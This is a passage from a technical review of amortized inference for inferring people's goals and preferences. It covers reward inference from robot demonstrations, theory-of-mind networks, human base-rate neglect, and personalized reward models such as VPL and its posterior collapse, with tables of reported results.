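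The proof also shows that if the inferred reward is within δ of the posterior mean in every state, the policy's expected return is within 2δ / (1 − γ) of the best possible. For γ = 0.9, the value used in the experiments, errors of up to 0.1 per state can reduce expected return by up to 2. The bound depends on the largest error in any state, but training minimizes the average error over sampled states. A network can therefore have a very low average error and still be badly wrong in a state that matters for the robot's policy.

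### Gestures and misdirected demonstrations

The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target or move an object to one. A score of 1 means being at the goal the whole time, and 0 means staying, on average, as far away as at the start. In the main experiment, SRI trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. For the pick-and-place tasks, the demonstrations were gestures in which the hand reached towards the goal without touching the object. The object's average score over 30 trials was as follows:

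| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 0.903 |
| Reinforcement learning on SRI's reward | 0.822 |
| Three imitation-learning methods | −0.001 each |

SRI's result was close to the one obtained with the true reward. The imitation methods were very unlikely to succeed, because a robot that copies a gesture never picks up the object, and they had no reward labels from which to learn what a gesture means. The comparison shows that SRI can learn an arbitrary code for goals from labelled examples, but it doesn't test SRI against another method that has the same labels.

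In another test, the hand reached for a point shifted towards the centre of the workspace or mirrored through it. SRI's policies stayed nearly optimal however large the shift, while the imitation methods got worse as the demonstrations moved further from the true goal. The shift was the same in every task, so the point the hand reached for still revealed the true goal. But when the hand sometimes reached for random places instead, SRI's performance fell as the randomness increased, though less than that of the imitation methods.

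Schwarzer and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. For the reaching tasks in this test, the hand drew a circle around the mirror image of the goal:

| Task | Training tasks | 100 labelled states per task | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 80 | 0.495 | 0.792 | 0.812 |
| Reaching | 320 | 0.780 | 0.866 | 0.893 |
| Reaching | 1,280 | 0.860 | 0.916 | 0.930 |
| Pick-and-place | 80 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.502 |
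| Pick-and-place | 320 | 0.221 | 0.768 | 0.708 |
| Pick-and-place | 1,280 | 0.614 | 0.715 | 0.784 |

With the true reward, the scores were 0.957 for reaching and 0.903 for pick-and-place. For reaching, the variety of goals mattered more than the number of labels. Training on 1,280 tasks with 100 labels each scored 0.860, while training on 80 tasks with 10,000 labels each scored 0.812, despite using about six times as many labels. If this holds for people, data on many goals will be more useful than detailed data on a few.

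In the middle row for pick-and-place, the score fell when the number of labels rose from 1,000 to 10,000. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the irregular results to limited capacity, and report that larger networks improved steadily with more data. The drop is also small enough to be chance, given standard errors of 0.052 and 0.059.

### Errors in particular states

SRI's failures were concentrated in states that the robot might visit but that the labelled sample left out. The network sometimes gave these states high rewards by mistake, creating false optima where a policy trained on the reward can settle instead of at the goal.

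Another failure came from limited capacity. To move an object, a robot needs small "shaping" rewards that lead its hand to the object and encourage it to grasp, as well as a large bonus for success. Squared error gives more weight to the bonus. For example, ignoring a bonus of 5 in 1% of the sampled states adds 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 to the loss, while ignoring a shaping reward of 0.5 in 10% of the states adds 0.10 × 0.5² = 0.025. A network with room to learn only one of the two will learn the bonus, but without the shaping rewards to guide it to the object, the robot may never receive that bonus.

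Schwarzer and colleagues saw the same trade-off in practice. Their networks predicted success well but shaping rewards less well, and the resulting policies often failed to grasp the object. To correct this, they raised the share of pick-and-place states in the training sample from 5% to 20% over the course of training.

The two failures have different causes. The grasping failure is what we would expect from an amortization error, because one limited network had to cover all tasks and states and lost accuracy where the loss penalized errors least. The false optima come from missing data, and a separate network for each task, trained on the same states, could have them too. Schwarzer and colleagues did not fit separate networks for comparison, so the size of the amortization error is unknown.

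### Where the labels come from

Training SRI requires the true rewards behind the behaviour it learns from, which are easy to obtain in a simulator. Researchers could also assign people goals and record how they pursue or indicate them, but people may behave differently when the goals are their own. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that for implicit goals, human labellers could supply the rewards, or software could estimate them from speech and facial expressions. SRI would then learn to reproduce any mistakes in those estimates.

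Meta-inverse reinforcement learning avoids the need for labels by learning what related tasks have in common. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) train a model on unlabelled demonstrations of many related tasks, with a hidden variable representing the task each demonstration belongs to. The model can then infer the reward for a new but similar task from a single demonstration. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that such methods don't by themselves handle poor demonstrations. If a person reaches left but wants what is on the right, for example, unlabelled demonstrations don't reveal the mistake.

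### Theory-of-mind networks

In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to do something similar for artificial agents in grid worlds, and explicitly amortized the inference to make it fast. One part of ToMnet summarizes an agent's past episodes, another summarizes the current episode so far, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. ToMnet adds the summaries of past episodes instead of averaging them, so the total can reflect how many there were.

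A simple experiment compared ToMnet with exact Bayesian inference. Each agent chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, most agents nearly always repeated a favourite action, while agents in another were much more random. If α is the parameter that controls how evenly the probabilities are spread, the exact probability that an agent will repeat the one action seen so far is

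(α + 1) / (5α + 1).

After seeing an agent take an action once in a given state, exact inference gives a probability of 0.96 that the agent will repeat it there if the agent comes from the predictable population (α = 0.01), and 0.25 if it comes from the random one (α = 3). ToMnet's predictions were close to the exact ones for its training population. On a different population, its error was about what exact inference with the training population's prior would produce. The amortization error was therefore small, but ToMnet could still badly misjudge an agent from an unfamiliar population.

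Amortization errors can be larger on harder tasks. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, simulated a game in which Alice tries to bring two of ten blocks together and Bob either helps or hinders her. To judge Bob's intention, an observer has to work out what Bob thinks Alice wants. Exact inference checks all 90 combinations of their goals. As more actions were observed, a version of ToMnet improved more slowly than exact inference and levelled off at a lower accuracy.

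The researchers also trained a network to guess Alice's goal from her actions. It was right only about 17% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. They then used it to propose a few goals, and a planner scored how well each one explained the actions. This hybrid was about as accurate as exact inference while using only six of the 90 combinations, so an inaccurate inverse network can still help narrow a search. But the planner had also generated the agents' behaviour, an advantage that isn't available when inferring the goals of real people.

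### Reading a destination from a path

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) compares a more recent network with inverse planning on simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian heads for one of 24 destinations, and some wrongly believe that certain places are closed. The network infers a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from their earlier trips and current path, then uses both to predict the destination. It learns from the simulator's true preferences, beliefs and destinations. The inverse planner uses a Boltzmann likelihood, which suits the nearly shortest paths in the simulation, and bases its prior on how often the pedestrian has visited each place.

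| Share of the path seen | Network | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

The network did slightly better in the middle of the path, where the prior still matters a lot and the planner's visit counts provide only a rough one. Once the whole path was visible, the planner did much better. The network's input then included the destination, which is the last step of the path, but its encoder averages over all the steps and so dilutes the last one. The network also has no built-in model of how pedestrians choose routes.

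Since the evidence was sufficient, most of the network's error on complete paths must come from inference. Its accuracy was 56.9% for new pedestrians, so unfamiliar people were not the main problem. But the training set had only 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians, and more data might have narrowed the difference. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), a simpler encoder, based on a mean-field approximation and with fewer parameters, inferred goals better than one that took in the full trajectory.

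The network was poor at detecting false beliefs, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 33% on validation data. Removing the belief component changed the accuracy of its destination predictions by less than one percentage point. Correctly predicting where someone is going is therefore poor evidence that such a network has inferred their reasons for going there.

### Tests on real people

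All the results described so far come from artificial agents. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included people, but tested predictions of their actions rather than their goals. Ten participants acted out ten instructions in a grid world, such as patrolling the edge or carrying blocks to a corner. The researchers compared several methods of predicting what a player would do next, including a neural network modelled on ToMnet, and had another 25 people make the same kind of predictions.

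The best method, ROTE, uses a language model to write short programs that might explain the player's behaviour, then weights each program with Bayes' rule by how well it fits. It predicted people's actions significantly better than the ToMnet-style network did. When predicting several steps ahead, ROTE was right 33% of the time, compared with 16% for AutoToM, which combines a language model with inverse planning. Random guessing among six actions would be right about as often as AutoToM was. However, AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models tested, so its result may reflect the implementation more than inverse planning itself.

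On average, ROTE predicted a player's next action about as well as the human predictors, who had seen three extra examples of the player's behaviour. It beat them on some repetitive routines, but they were much better at predicting some goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Predicting a routine requires no inference about what the player wants, so ROTE's average score overstates how well it would read goals. The players were also following assigned instructions, whereas a system that serves people has to infer goals they chose themselves.

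## Which people and which inputs are misread most?

A shared encoder can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about some people. One hypothesis is that an encoder with limited capacity fits common cases better than rare ones, because training minimizes the average loss. It would then misread people with unusual preferences most, along with people who give much more or much less evidence than usual. Experiments on human reasoning support parts of this hypothesis. In reward models that adapt to individual users, however, the best-documented failure is that the model ignores its information about the user and gives everyone the same reward.

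### Why errors should fall on rare cases

Suppose an encoder serves a majority and a minority, and one of its settings has a different ideal value for each group. If the setting suited one group perfectly, the gap for the other would be 1 nat, and each group's gap grows with the square of the distance from its ideal value. When the minority makes up a share p of the training data, the setting with the lowest average loss lies a fraction p of the way from the majority's ideal to the minority's. The gaps are then

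majority gap = p² and minority gap = (1 − p)².

| Minority's share | Minority gap | Majority gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

As the minority shrinks, the average gap falls but the minority's gap rises. With an average gap of 0.01 nats, which looks excellent, one user in a hundred has a gap about 100 times as large. The single weight in the recipe app caused errors in the same way, except that the app's two groups differed in how many answers they gave.

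If the hypothesis is right, an encoder trained mostly on the former minority should misread the former majority, even when each person supplies the same evidence as before. A larger encoder should help the minority most, and fitting a badly misread person separately should remove the error. The hypothesis would be wrong if rare and common cases had similar gaps, or if the errors fell on the same cases after the training mix changed.

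An encoder with the best possible average score would be exact even on rare cases, so averaging doesn't cause these errors by itself. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a theorem from statistics: no prediction method has a better average log score than exact Bayesian prediction. To reach that score, the encoder would need enough capacity to represent every exact answer, and training would have to find the right weights. Binz and colleagues see capacity as the smaller obstacle, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. They know of no theorem that guarantees training will succeed, but similar networks often come close to exact inference in practice. Even then, a gap of 1 nat on one user in a thousand adds only 0.001 nats to the average, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to correct it.

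A system can also misread unusual people without any amortization gap. In the recipe app, when a user's true taste for spicy food is 3 and their only answer is 3, exact inference gives an estimate of 0.6. ToMnet's errors on an unfamiliar population were of this kind. A fair test of the hypothesis must therefore compare the encoder's output with the exact posterior rather than with what the person wants.

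Another possible cause is that the training data contain too few unusual people. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would reduce that error, but it wouldn't help an encoder that lacks capacity. The linear network that Sun and colleagues analysed misread some unusual people even with unlimited data, which makes it the clearest example so far of a real amortization gap for such people.

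*Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) points out that transformers by default spend the same computation on every input, whereas people can look for more information before committing in ambiguous cases. Ambiguous requests may therefore have larger gaps than clear ones, even if both are common in training.

### People also learn which evidence to ignore

Psychologists have documented two opposite errors in how people combine a prior with new evidence. In base-rate neglect, people give the prior too little weight. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. The probability that someone with a positive result has the disease is

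0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.09,

but a person who ignores the base rate of 1% would put it at 0.91. In conservatism, people do the reverse and revise their beliefs too little when they see the evidence.

Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2020) proposed a common explanation for conservatism and base-rate neglect in *A theory of learning to infer*. In their theory, people learn an approximate mapping from problems to answers instead of applying Bayes' rule afresh each time. Because the mapping has limited capacity, it fits the kinds of problem people usually meet. Dasgupta and colleagues modeled the mapping with a neural network, which reproduced both biases when it had a single hidden unit.

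A simple example shows how the mix of problems could produce either error. Imagine a learner so limited that it can use only one of the two numbers in a problem:

| Problem | Exact answer | Using only the evidence | Using only the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 60%, evidence favours the hypothesis 9 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Base rate 10%, evidence favours the hypothesis 3 to 2 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

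If most training problems resemble the one in the top row, relying on the evidence works well for the learner, with an error of only 0.03. On a problem like the one in the bottom row, the same habit gives an error of 0.46 and looks like base-rate neglect. A learner trained mostly on problems like the bottom one would rely on the base rate and look conservative when the evidence was strong.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this prediction on people, in an experiment Gershman describes in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022). Some participants repeatedly saw problems in which the evidence was highly informative and the base rates were not. They in effect learned to ignore the base rates, and then made errors on test problems where the base rates mattered most. Participants who had practised on informative base rates and weak evidence made the opposite errors, so the two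 groups answered the same test problems differently.

This is good evidence for the hypothesis because the errors changed with the training mix. If participants had combined the two numbers by a fixed rule, even a biased one, both groups would have given the same answers. The experiment is less informative about why the errors changed. Participants may have lacked the capacity to handle both kinds of problem, or they may have stopped attending to a number they could have used because it had rarely mattered.

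Two other findings fit the same pattern but are easier to explain without amortization. Cohen, Sidlowski and Staub (2017) asked people to interpret medical tests and found that their answers strayed further from Bayes' rule when the probabilities were unbelievable, such as a false-positive rate of 80%. Gershman's explanation is that people devote their limited capacity to the distributions they often encounter, but the participants may have just distrusted the numbers. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, note that in some tasks people combine evidence with a bell-shaped prior nearly optimally, but that with skewed or two-peaked priors they take much longer to learn and appear to do worse. Such priors may be unfamiliar, but they are also harder to remember and to calculate with.

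Conservatism and base-rate neglect also describe only some of people's judgments. In an experiment with abstract problems, *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) found that 12% of predictions agreed with Bayes' rule, 5% ignored the base rate completely, and 25% fell between the two. The other 57% fell outside that range. A network that reproduces both biases could therefore still model most individual answers poorly.

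Psychologists also disagree about how general base-rate neglect is and how to measure it. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) cites Koehler's 1996 challenge to the view that base-rate neglect is universal, and distinguishes it from a second error, failing to account for how common the evidence is. Suppose one symptom appears in 24 patients, 18 of whom have a disease, and another appears in 8 patients, 6 of whom have it. Both symptoms predict the disease with probability 0.75, but someone who counts only the patients with both the symptom and the disease will trust the more common symptom more.

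Shavit argues that six standard families of learning and memory models can match the same measured weight for this second error, so a good fit doesn't show which one is right. Similarly, a network that reproduces base-rate neglect isn't necessarily the right model of it. Experiments that change what people practise on, and so change their errors, are more informative.

### A reward model with a vector for each user

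In machine learning, Variational Preference Learning (VPL) has the kind of encoder that the hypothesis concerns. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPL for populations whose preferences conflict, such as users who want detailed answers and users who want short ones.

The encoder reads a set of comparisons from one user, each labelled with the option that the user chose. It outputs a mean and a variance for each number in a user vector z, which stands for whatever the comparisons reveal about that person. A second network, the decoder, takes in a prompt x, an answer y and the user vector, and outputs a reward r(x, y, z). The same answer can therefore have a high reward for one user and a low one for another. The Bradley–Terry model turns the rewards into a probability for each choice,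 and training maximizes the average over users of

E_q[ log σ( r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z) ) ] − λ × KL( q(z | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term rewards vectors that help predict the user's choices. The second keeps the encoder's output close to the prior p(z), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. A new user answers a few comparisons, and the encoder infers their vector in one pass. All users share the same encoder, so VPL can have an amortization gap across people.

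Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the learned rewards varied widely with z, which makes it hard to train one policy for many users. They therefore replaced each raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to others, which always lies between 0 and 1. They report that VPL predicted rewards 10% to 25% more accurately than earlier methods on language tasks with conflicting preferences.

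### How VPL can end up with one reward for everyone

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can undergo posterior collapse during training, which leaves the inferred variable z with no information about the user. The encoder then produces the same distribution over z for every user, and the decoder predicts the same rewards for every user.

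The tests of VPL used simulated users from two sources. In *Pets*, every comparison uses the same prompt, a request to talk about a kind of pet, and the answers describe a dog, a cat, a rabbit or a bird. Both types of user like birds most and rabbits least, but they disagree about dogs and cats. *UF-P* is much more varied, with prompts and answers from an existing dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer on several qualities. Each simulated user chooses according to one of those qualities. In *UF-P-2*, some users value helpfulness and others value honesty. *UF-P-4* adds users who value instruction-following and users who value truthfulness.

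To detect collapse, Kim and Kim used a swap test. They exchanged the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's comparisons and gave the result to the encoder as if it came from a new user with opposite tastes. A working encoder should give the two users different vectors. On *Pets* with a 3-billion-parameter model, the means changed sign and the variances stayed the same. With an 8-billion-parameter model, neither the means nor the variances changed, so the encoder no longer distinguished the two users.

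Kim and Kim also counted active units, the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably from one user to another. On *UF-P-4*, VPL had none, with either model and at each of three penalty weights λ. Its accuracy at predicting choices was about the same as that of an ordinary reward model with no user vector:

| Dataset | Model size | One reward for everyone | VPL | Swap-guided method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
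| *Pets* | 3 billion | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| *Pets* | 8 billion | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100.0% |
| *UF-P-2* | 3 billion | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| *UF-P-2* | 8 billion | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| *UF-P-4* | 3 billion | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| *UF-P-4* | 8 billion | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

In the *UF-P-2* rows, VPL predicted choices no better than a single reward for everyone. Its encoder did not collapse, since about 90% of its units were active on that dataset at the penalty weight used for this table. An encoder can therefore give users different vectors without capturing anything that helps predict what they want.

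The last column shows Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), which adds three parts to VPL:

- **A guidance loss** penalizes the encoder unless swapping a user's choices reverses the direction of the mean and leaves the pattern of variances unchanged.
- **A normalizing flow** reshapes the encoder's bell curve, using the information that reverses under a swap to shift it and the information that doesn't to stretch it.
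- **Adaptive conditioning** lets the user vector rescale and shift the decoder's internal representation of each prompt and answer, so that the vector can have more influence for some users than for others.

SPL never collapsed in the settings that Kim and Kim tested. Its gain was about 5 percentage points on *UF-P-4* but only about 1 on *UF-P-2*. When they reversed a random quarter of the labels in *UF-P-4*, SPL's accuracy with the smaller model hardly changed, at 61.4%. The method's own developers ran these tests on simulated users who each care about a single quality, and real people seldom have preferences that simple.

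### Why the amortization gap can be zero

A collapsed model misreads everyone whose preferences differ from the shared reward, but its amortization gap can be zero. If the decoder ignores z, the probability of a user's choices is the same for every value of z. Bayes' rule then gives

p(z | choices) ∝ p(choices | z) × p(z) = constant × p(z),

so the exact posterior is the prior, whatever the user chose. An encoder that outputs the prior for everybody is exactly right. The approximation gap is also zero, because the prior is a bell curve and the encoder can output bell curves.

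In Kim and Kim's collapsed encoders, the means approached 0 and the variances approached 1, which are the prior's values. Replacing a user's vector with random noise from the prior barely changed the predicted choices.

In the earlier example, 80% of people want a short answer to a prompt and 20% want a long one. A single reward gives a 0.73 probability of choosing the short answer, but the true probability for the minority is 0.12. A collapsed VPL would still predict 0.73 on the next comparison for someone who had chosen the long answer twenty times in a row. This inference is correct given the decoder's model of people, so the error lies in that model.

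Anyone who measured only the amortization gap would therefore conclude that this encoder was perfect. The swap test would reveal the problem, and so would comparing each group's accuracy with that of an ordinary reward model. Inferring z more accurately couldn't help the minority, because no value of z changes the reward.

### Does a lagging encoder cause the collapse?

Even when a collapsed model has no amortization gap, an earlier gap may have caused the collapse. He, Spokoyny, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019) proposed this explanation for variational autoencoders in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*. Early in training, the decoder keeps changing and the encoder lags behind it, leaving the encoder's output far from the exact posterior. The decoder gets little useful information from z and learns to ignore it. The exact posterior then moves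 to the prior, the encoder follows, and the gap disappears.

Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why VPL's decoder learns to ignore z, the vector that summarizes a user's comparisons. The first, which is close to this account, is that noisy feedback and the difficulty of compressing the comparisons into one vector make the encoder's output unstable. The second is that a prompt and an answer already contain enough information for the decoder to predict most choices, so it could ignore z even if the encoder inferred it perfectly.

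SPL's results suggest that the latter explanation is incomplete. On *UF-P-4*, changes to the method raised accuracy from 57% to 62%, so the data did contain useful differences between users. Most of the improvement came from changing the encoder. With the larger model, no combination without the flow scored above 57.2% or had any active units. The flow scored 59.1% alone and 62.1% with the guidance loss. Adaptive conditioning, which changes the decoder, had no effect by itself.

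The reason the flow worked is less clear. Its extra layers may have compensated for a weak encoder, as in Cremer and colleagues' experiments. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding a standard flow to VPL raised accuracy only to 58.0% with the smaller model and 58.7% with the larger one. The way SPL's flow handles swapped preferences also seems to matter.

Another common suspect is the KL penalty, but Kim and Kim's results don't fit that explanation well either. If the penalty alone caused the collapse, weakening it should have helped, but on *UF-P-2* both models collapsed at the lowest penalty weight:

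| Penalty weight λ | Active units, 3 billion parameters | Active units, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.000003 | 88% | 91% |
| 0.00003 | 14% | 91% |

Such small weights also cast doubt on VPL's uncertainty estimates. For a single comparison, the distribution that maximizes the training objective is proportional to p(z) × p(choice | z)^(1/λ). With λ = 0.000003, one choice counts as if the user had made it about 330,000 times. An encoder that learned this distribution well would be far too confident about each user, even if it never collapsed.

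None of these results tests the lag directly. Researchers could do so by keeping VPL's architecture unchanged and updating the encoder many times for each decoder update. If the collapse disappeared, lag would be the likely cause. If it remained even when each user's vector was optimized separately, the cause would have to be in the decoder, the data or the objective.

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, also report collapse in a version of VPL for federated learning, where each user's data stay on a separate device (the client) and only model updates and summaries leave it. They attribute the collapse to the small amount of data per client, which they say lets the KL penalty dominate. Their remedy, FedVPA-GP, replaces the standard prior with a weighted mixture of other clients' distributions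 and adds a loss that separates different kinds of user.

The collapse in their version of VPL may have been partial. With ten clients and a small Qwen model, GPT-4o judged VPL's answers more helpful than a baseline's 62.2% of the time, compared with 48.9% for FedBiscuit, a federated method with one reward for everyone. If the model had completely stopped distinguishing between users, personalization shouldn't have helped that much, so either some information about the users survived or the gain came from other differences between the methods.

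### Do minorities and new users get worse results?

Koo and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that change the size of each preference group. Some of their ten clients held only comparisons about helpfulness and the rest held only comparisons about harmlessness. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's answers to the baseline's, arranged by the share of clients that held the relevant kind of comparison:

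| Share of clients | Helpfulness, one reward | Helpfulness, FedVPA-GP | Harmlessness, one reward | Harmlessness, FedVPA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51.2% | 68.3% | 78.2% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 49.1% | 68.1% | 75.5% | 89.1% |
| 50% | 48.9% | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.2% |
| 30% | 45.3% | 65.6% | 72.1% | 87.1% |
| 20% | 44.2% | 64.9% | 70.2% | 87.2% |

Both methods did worse for a group when it was a minority, as the hypothesis predicts. The difference between an 80% share and a 20% share was 7 or 8 points with one reward for everyone and about 3 points with FedVPA-GP. If the encoder could serve only one group well, the difference should have been much bigger, so limited capacity was probably not a serious problem here.

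Even the 3 points may not come from amortization. When the minority's share was 20%, only two clients supplied its comparisons, so there was less data to learn from. FedVPA-GP's prior also depends on the other clients, and even exact inference would misread some of the minority if the prior favoured the majority. A judge scored the final answers, which reflect the inferred user vector only indirectly.

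New users were a bigger problem for the plain federated version of VPL. Koo and colleagues trained on ten clients, then used the encoder to infer vectors for ten others without updating its weights. Helpfulness fell from 56.2% for the training clients to 49.3% for the new ones, and harmlessness from 83.8% to 75.2%. A method with no personalization scored 79.2% on harmlessness for new clients, so personalizing with a poor encoder was worse than not personalizing. FedVPA-GP lost only 2 to 3 points. The new clients had the same two kinds of preference as the training clients, so VPL's losses came from unfamiliar individuals, not unusual preferences.

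Real users are harder to predict. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of preferences. The researchers kept only users with at least five comparisons, and only comparisons on which five automated judges tended to disagree. They put half of the users in the test set.

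| Reward model | Chatbot Arena, 3 billion | Chatbot Arena, 8 billion | PRISM, 3 billion | PRISM, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| One reward for everyone | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

VPL did worse than the ordinary reward model on both datasets, but the test was uneven. The ordinary model doesn't need several comparisons from the same person, so it could train on the much larger unfiltered datasets. VPL's training set for Chatbot Arena contained only 23 users, which is very few for an encoder that has to learn how people differ, however many comparisons each user makes.

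The same study suggests that real users' choices contain some personal information. SynthesizeMe prompts a language model to guess the reasons for a user's choices, keeps the guesses that help predict the user's other choices, and writes a short description of the person. A language model then judges new answers using that description and some of the user's past comparisons. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56.7% to 62.0%. Each additional comparison from a user added about 0.8 percentage points. Users who give little feedback therefore get less accurate predictions, but they would with exact inference too.

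The personal information was also fairly weak. Ryan and colleagues checked whether each description matched what the PRISM participant had said they wanted from a chatbot. With the largest model, descriptions matched their own user 56% of the time and a randomly chosen user 46% to 47% of the time. Adding descriptions to the ordinary reward model changed its accuracy by about 1 point or less. If most of what predicts people's choices is common to everyone, a decoder can do well on average while ignoring the user vector, and its errors on people who differ will barely affect its average accuracy.

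Accuracy averaged over hundreds of users can't show which users the encoder misreads most. *UF-P-4* is well suited to testing this because its user types are known and researchers can change how common each one is. They could train SPL with one type at 10% of users and again with the same type at 70%, keeping the number of comparisons from that type constant. For each test user, they could then freeze the decoder and compare the encoder's vector with one optimized for that user alone. If the hypothesis is right, the difference will be larger when the type is rare.

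## Does refining the estimate for each person or input close the gap?

A system can use the encoder's estimate as a starting point and then optimize the ELBO for the one person or input at hand, an approach known as semi-amortized inference. This can remove most of an amortization gap when the underlying model is sound and the objective includes the prior. Its value for real people is less clear. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) applies it to human values but doesn't report how well the system works without this refinement.

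### Improving one answer at a time

Let ψ stand for the numbers that the encoder outputs for one case, such as a mean and a variance. Refinement starts from the encoder's output, ψ₀, and repeats the update

ψₖ₊₁ = ψₖ + η × (gradient of the ELBO at ψₖ).

The gradient is the direction in which the ELBO rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. If the search succeeds, it ends at q*, the best distribution for this case within the family the encoder uses, and the amortization gap is gone. The approximation gap remains because the search is limited to that family.

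In the recipe app, the encoder trained on the ELBO multiplied every user's average answer by 0.5. Suppose two users both average 2, one from a single answer and the other from sixteen. The encoder estimates a taste of 1.0 for both, but the exact posterior means are 0.4 and 1.6. For a user with n answers, the gradient with respect to the estimated taste m is

n × (2 − m) / 4 − m.

The first term pulls the estimate towards the user's answers, and the second pulls it towards 0, the average taste in the population. At m = 1, the gradient is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 with one answer and 4 − 1 = 3 with sixteen. Refinement therefore moves the two estimates in opposite directions, although the encoder couldn't tell the users apart. With η = 0.05, the estimates change as follows:

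| Steps | One answer (exact 0.4) | Sixteen answers (exact 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.57 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 1.60 |

The estimate for the user with one answer improves more slowly because weak evidence makes the ELBO flatter. If every user gets ten refinement steps, about half of the encoder's error remains for this user and almost none for the other user.

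Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman (2017), in *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data*, used this procedure when training variational autoencoders. For each document, they refined the encoder's output and used the refined version to update the decoder. They then trained the encoder on the ELBO of its unrefined output. They were concerned that an untrained encoder's outputs are nearly random, so a decoder that learns from them may settle on a poor solution early in training.

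Each refinement step requires a forward and a backward pass through the decoder. Krishnan and colleagues used 100 steps per document for text and 50 per user for film ratings, whereas an encoder alone needs one pass per case. But refining the estimates for test documents always raised the ELBO, often by a lot, even after long training.

The benefit was largest for sparse data, in which each case contains only a few of many possible features. Surveys and recommender systems produce such data. The benefit was larger on Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, than on news articles, with 10,000. Krishnan and colleagues also found that the encoder nearly always did better when they scaled up rare words in its input, which suggests that it had been using them poorly. This fits the hypothesis that encoders make their largest errors on rare inputs, although the averages for whole datasets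 don't show which documents had the largest gaps.

### Training the encoder to give good starting points

An encoder trained on its own answers tries to correct errors that refinement would have corrected anyway. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, instead train the encoder on the ELBO after refinement. They therefore need to know how a change in the starting point affects the final answer. For one step, the chain rule gives

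dL/dψ₀ = (I + ηH) × dL/dψ₁,

where L is the ELBO after the step, I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the ELBO at ψ₀. With more steps, the calculation works backwards through each of them.

In the recipe app, H is −1.25 for users with one answer and −5 for users with sixteen. Each step therefore leaves 94% of the error for the first group and 75% for the second. If the encoder knows that ten steps will follow, it can concentrate on users with one answer, and its best weight falls from 0.5 to 0.21:

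| The encoder trains on | Weight | Average gap before refinement | Average gap after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer | 0.5 | 0.28 nats | 0.039 nats |
| The refined answer | 0.21 | 0.55 nats | 0.002 nats |

Without refinement, the encoder trained on refined answers is twice as bad as an ordinary encoder, but with refinement it leaves a gap about twenty times smaller. A company that trained an encoder this way and then skipped the refinement to save money would serve its users worse than with an ordinary one. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that unless they limited the size of the gradients, their model relied too much on refinement and the encoder's initial answers were poor.

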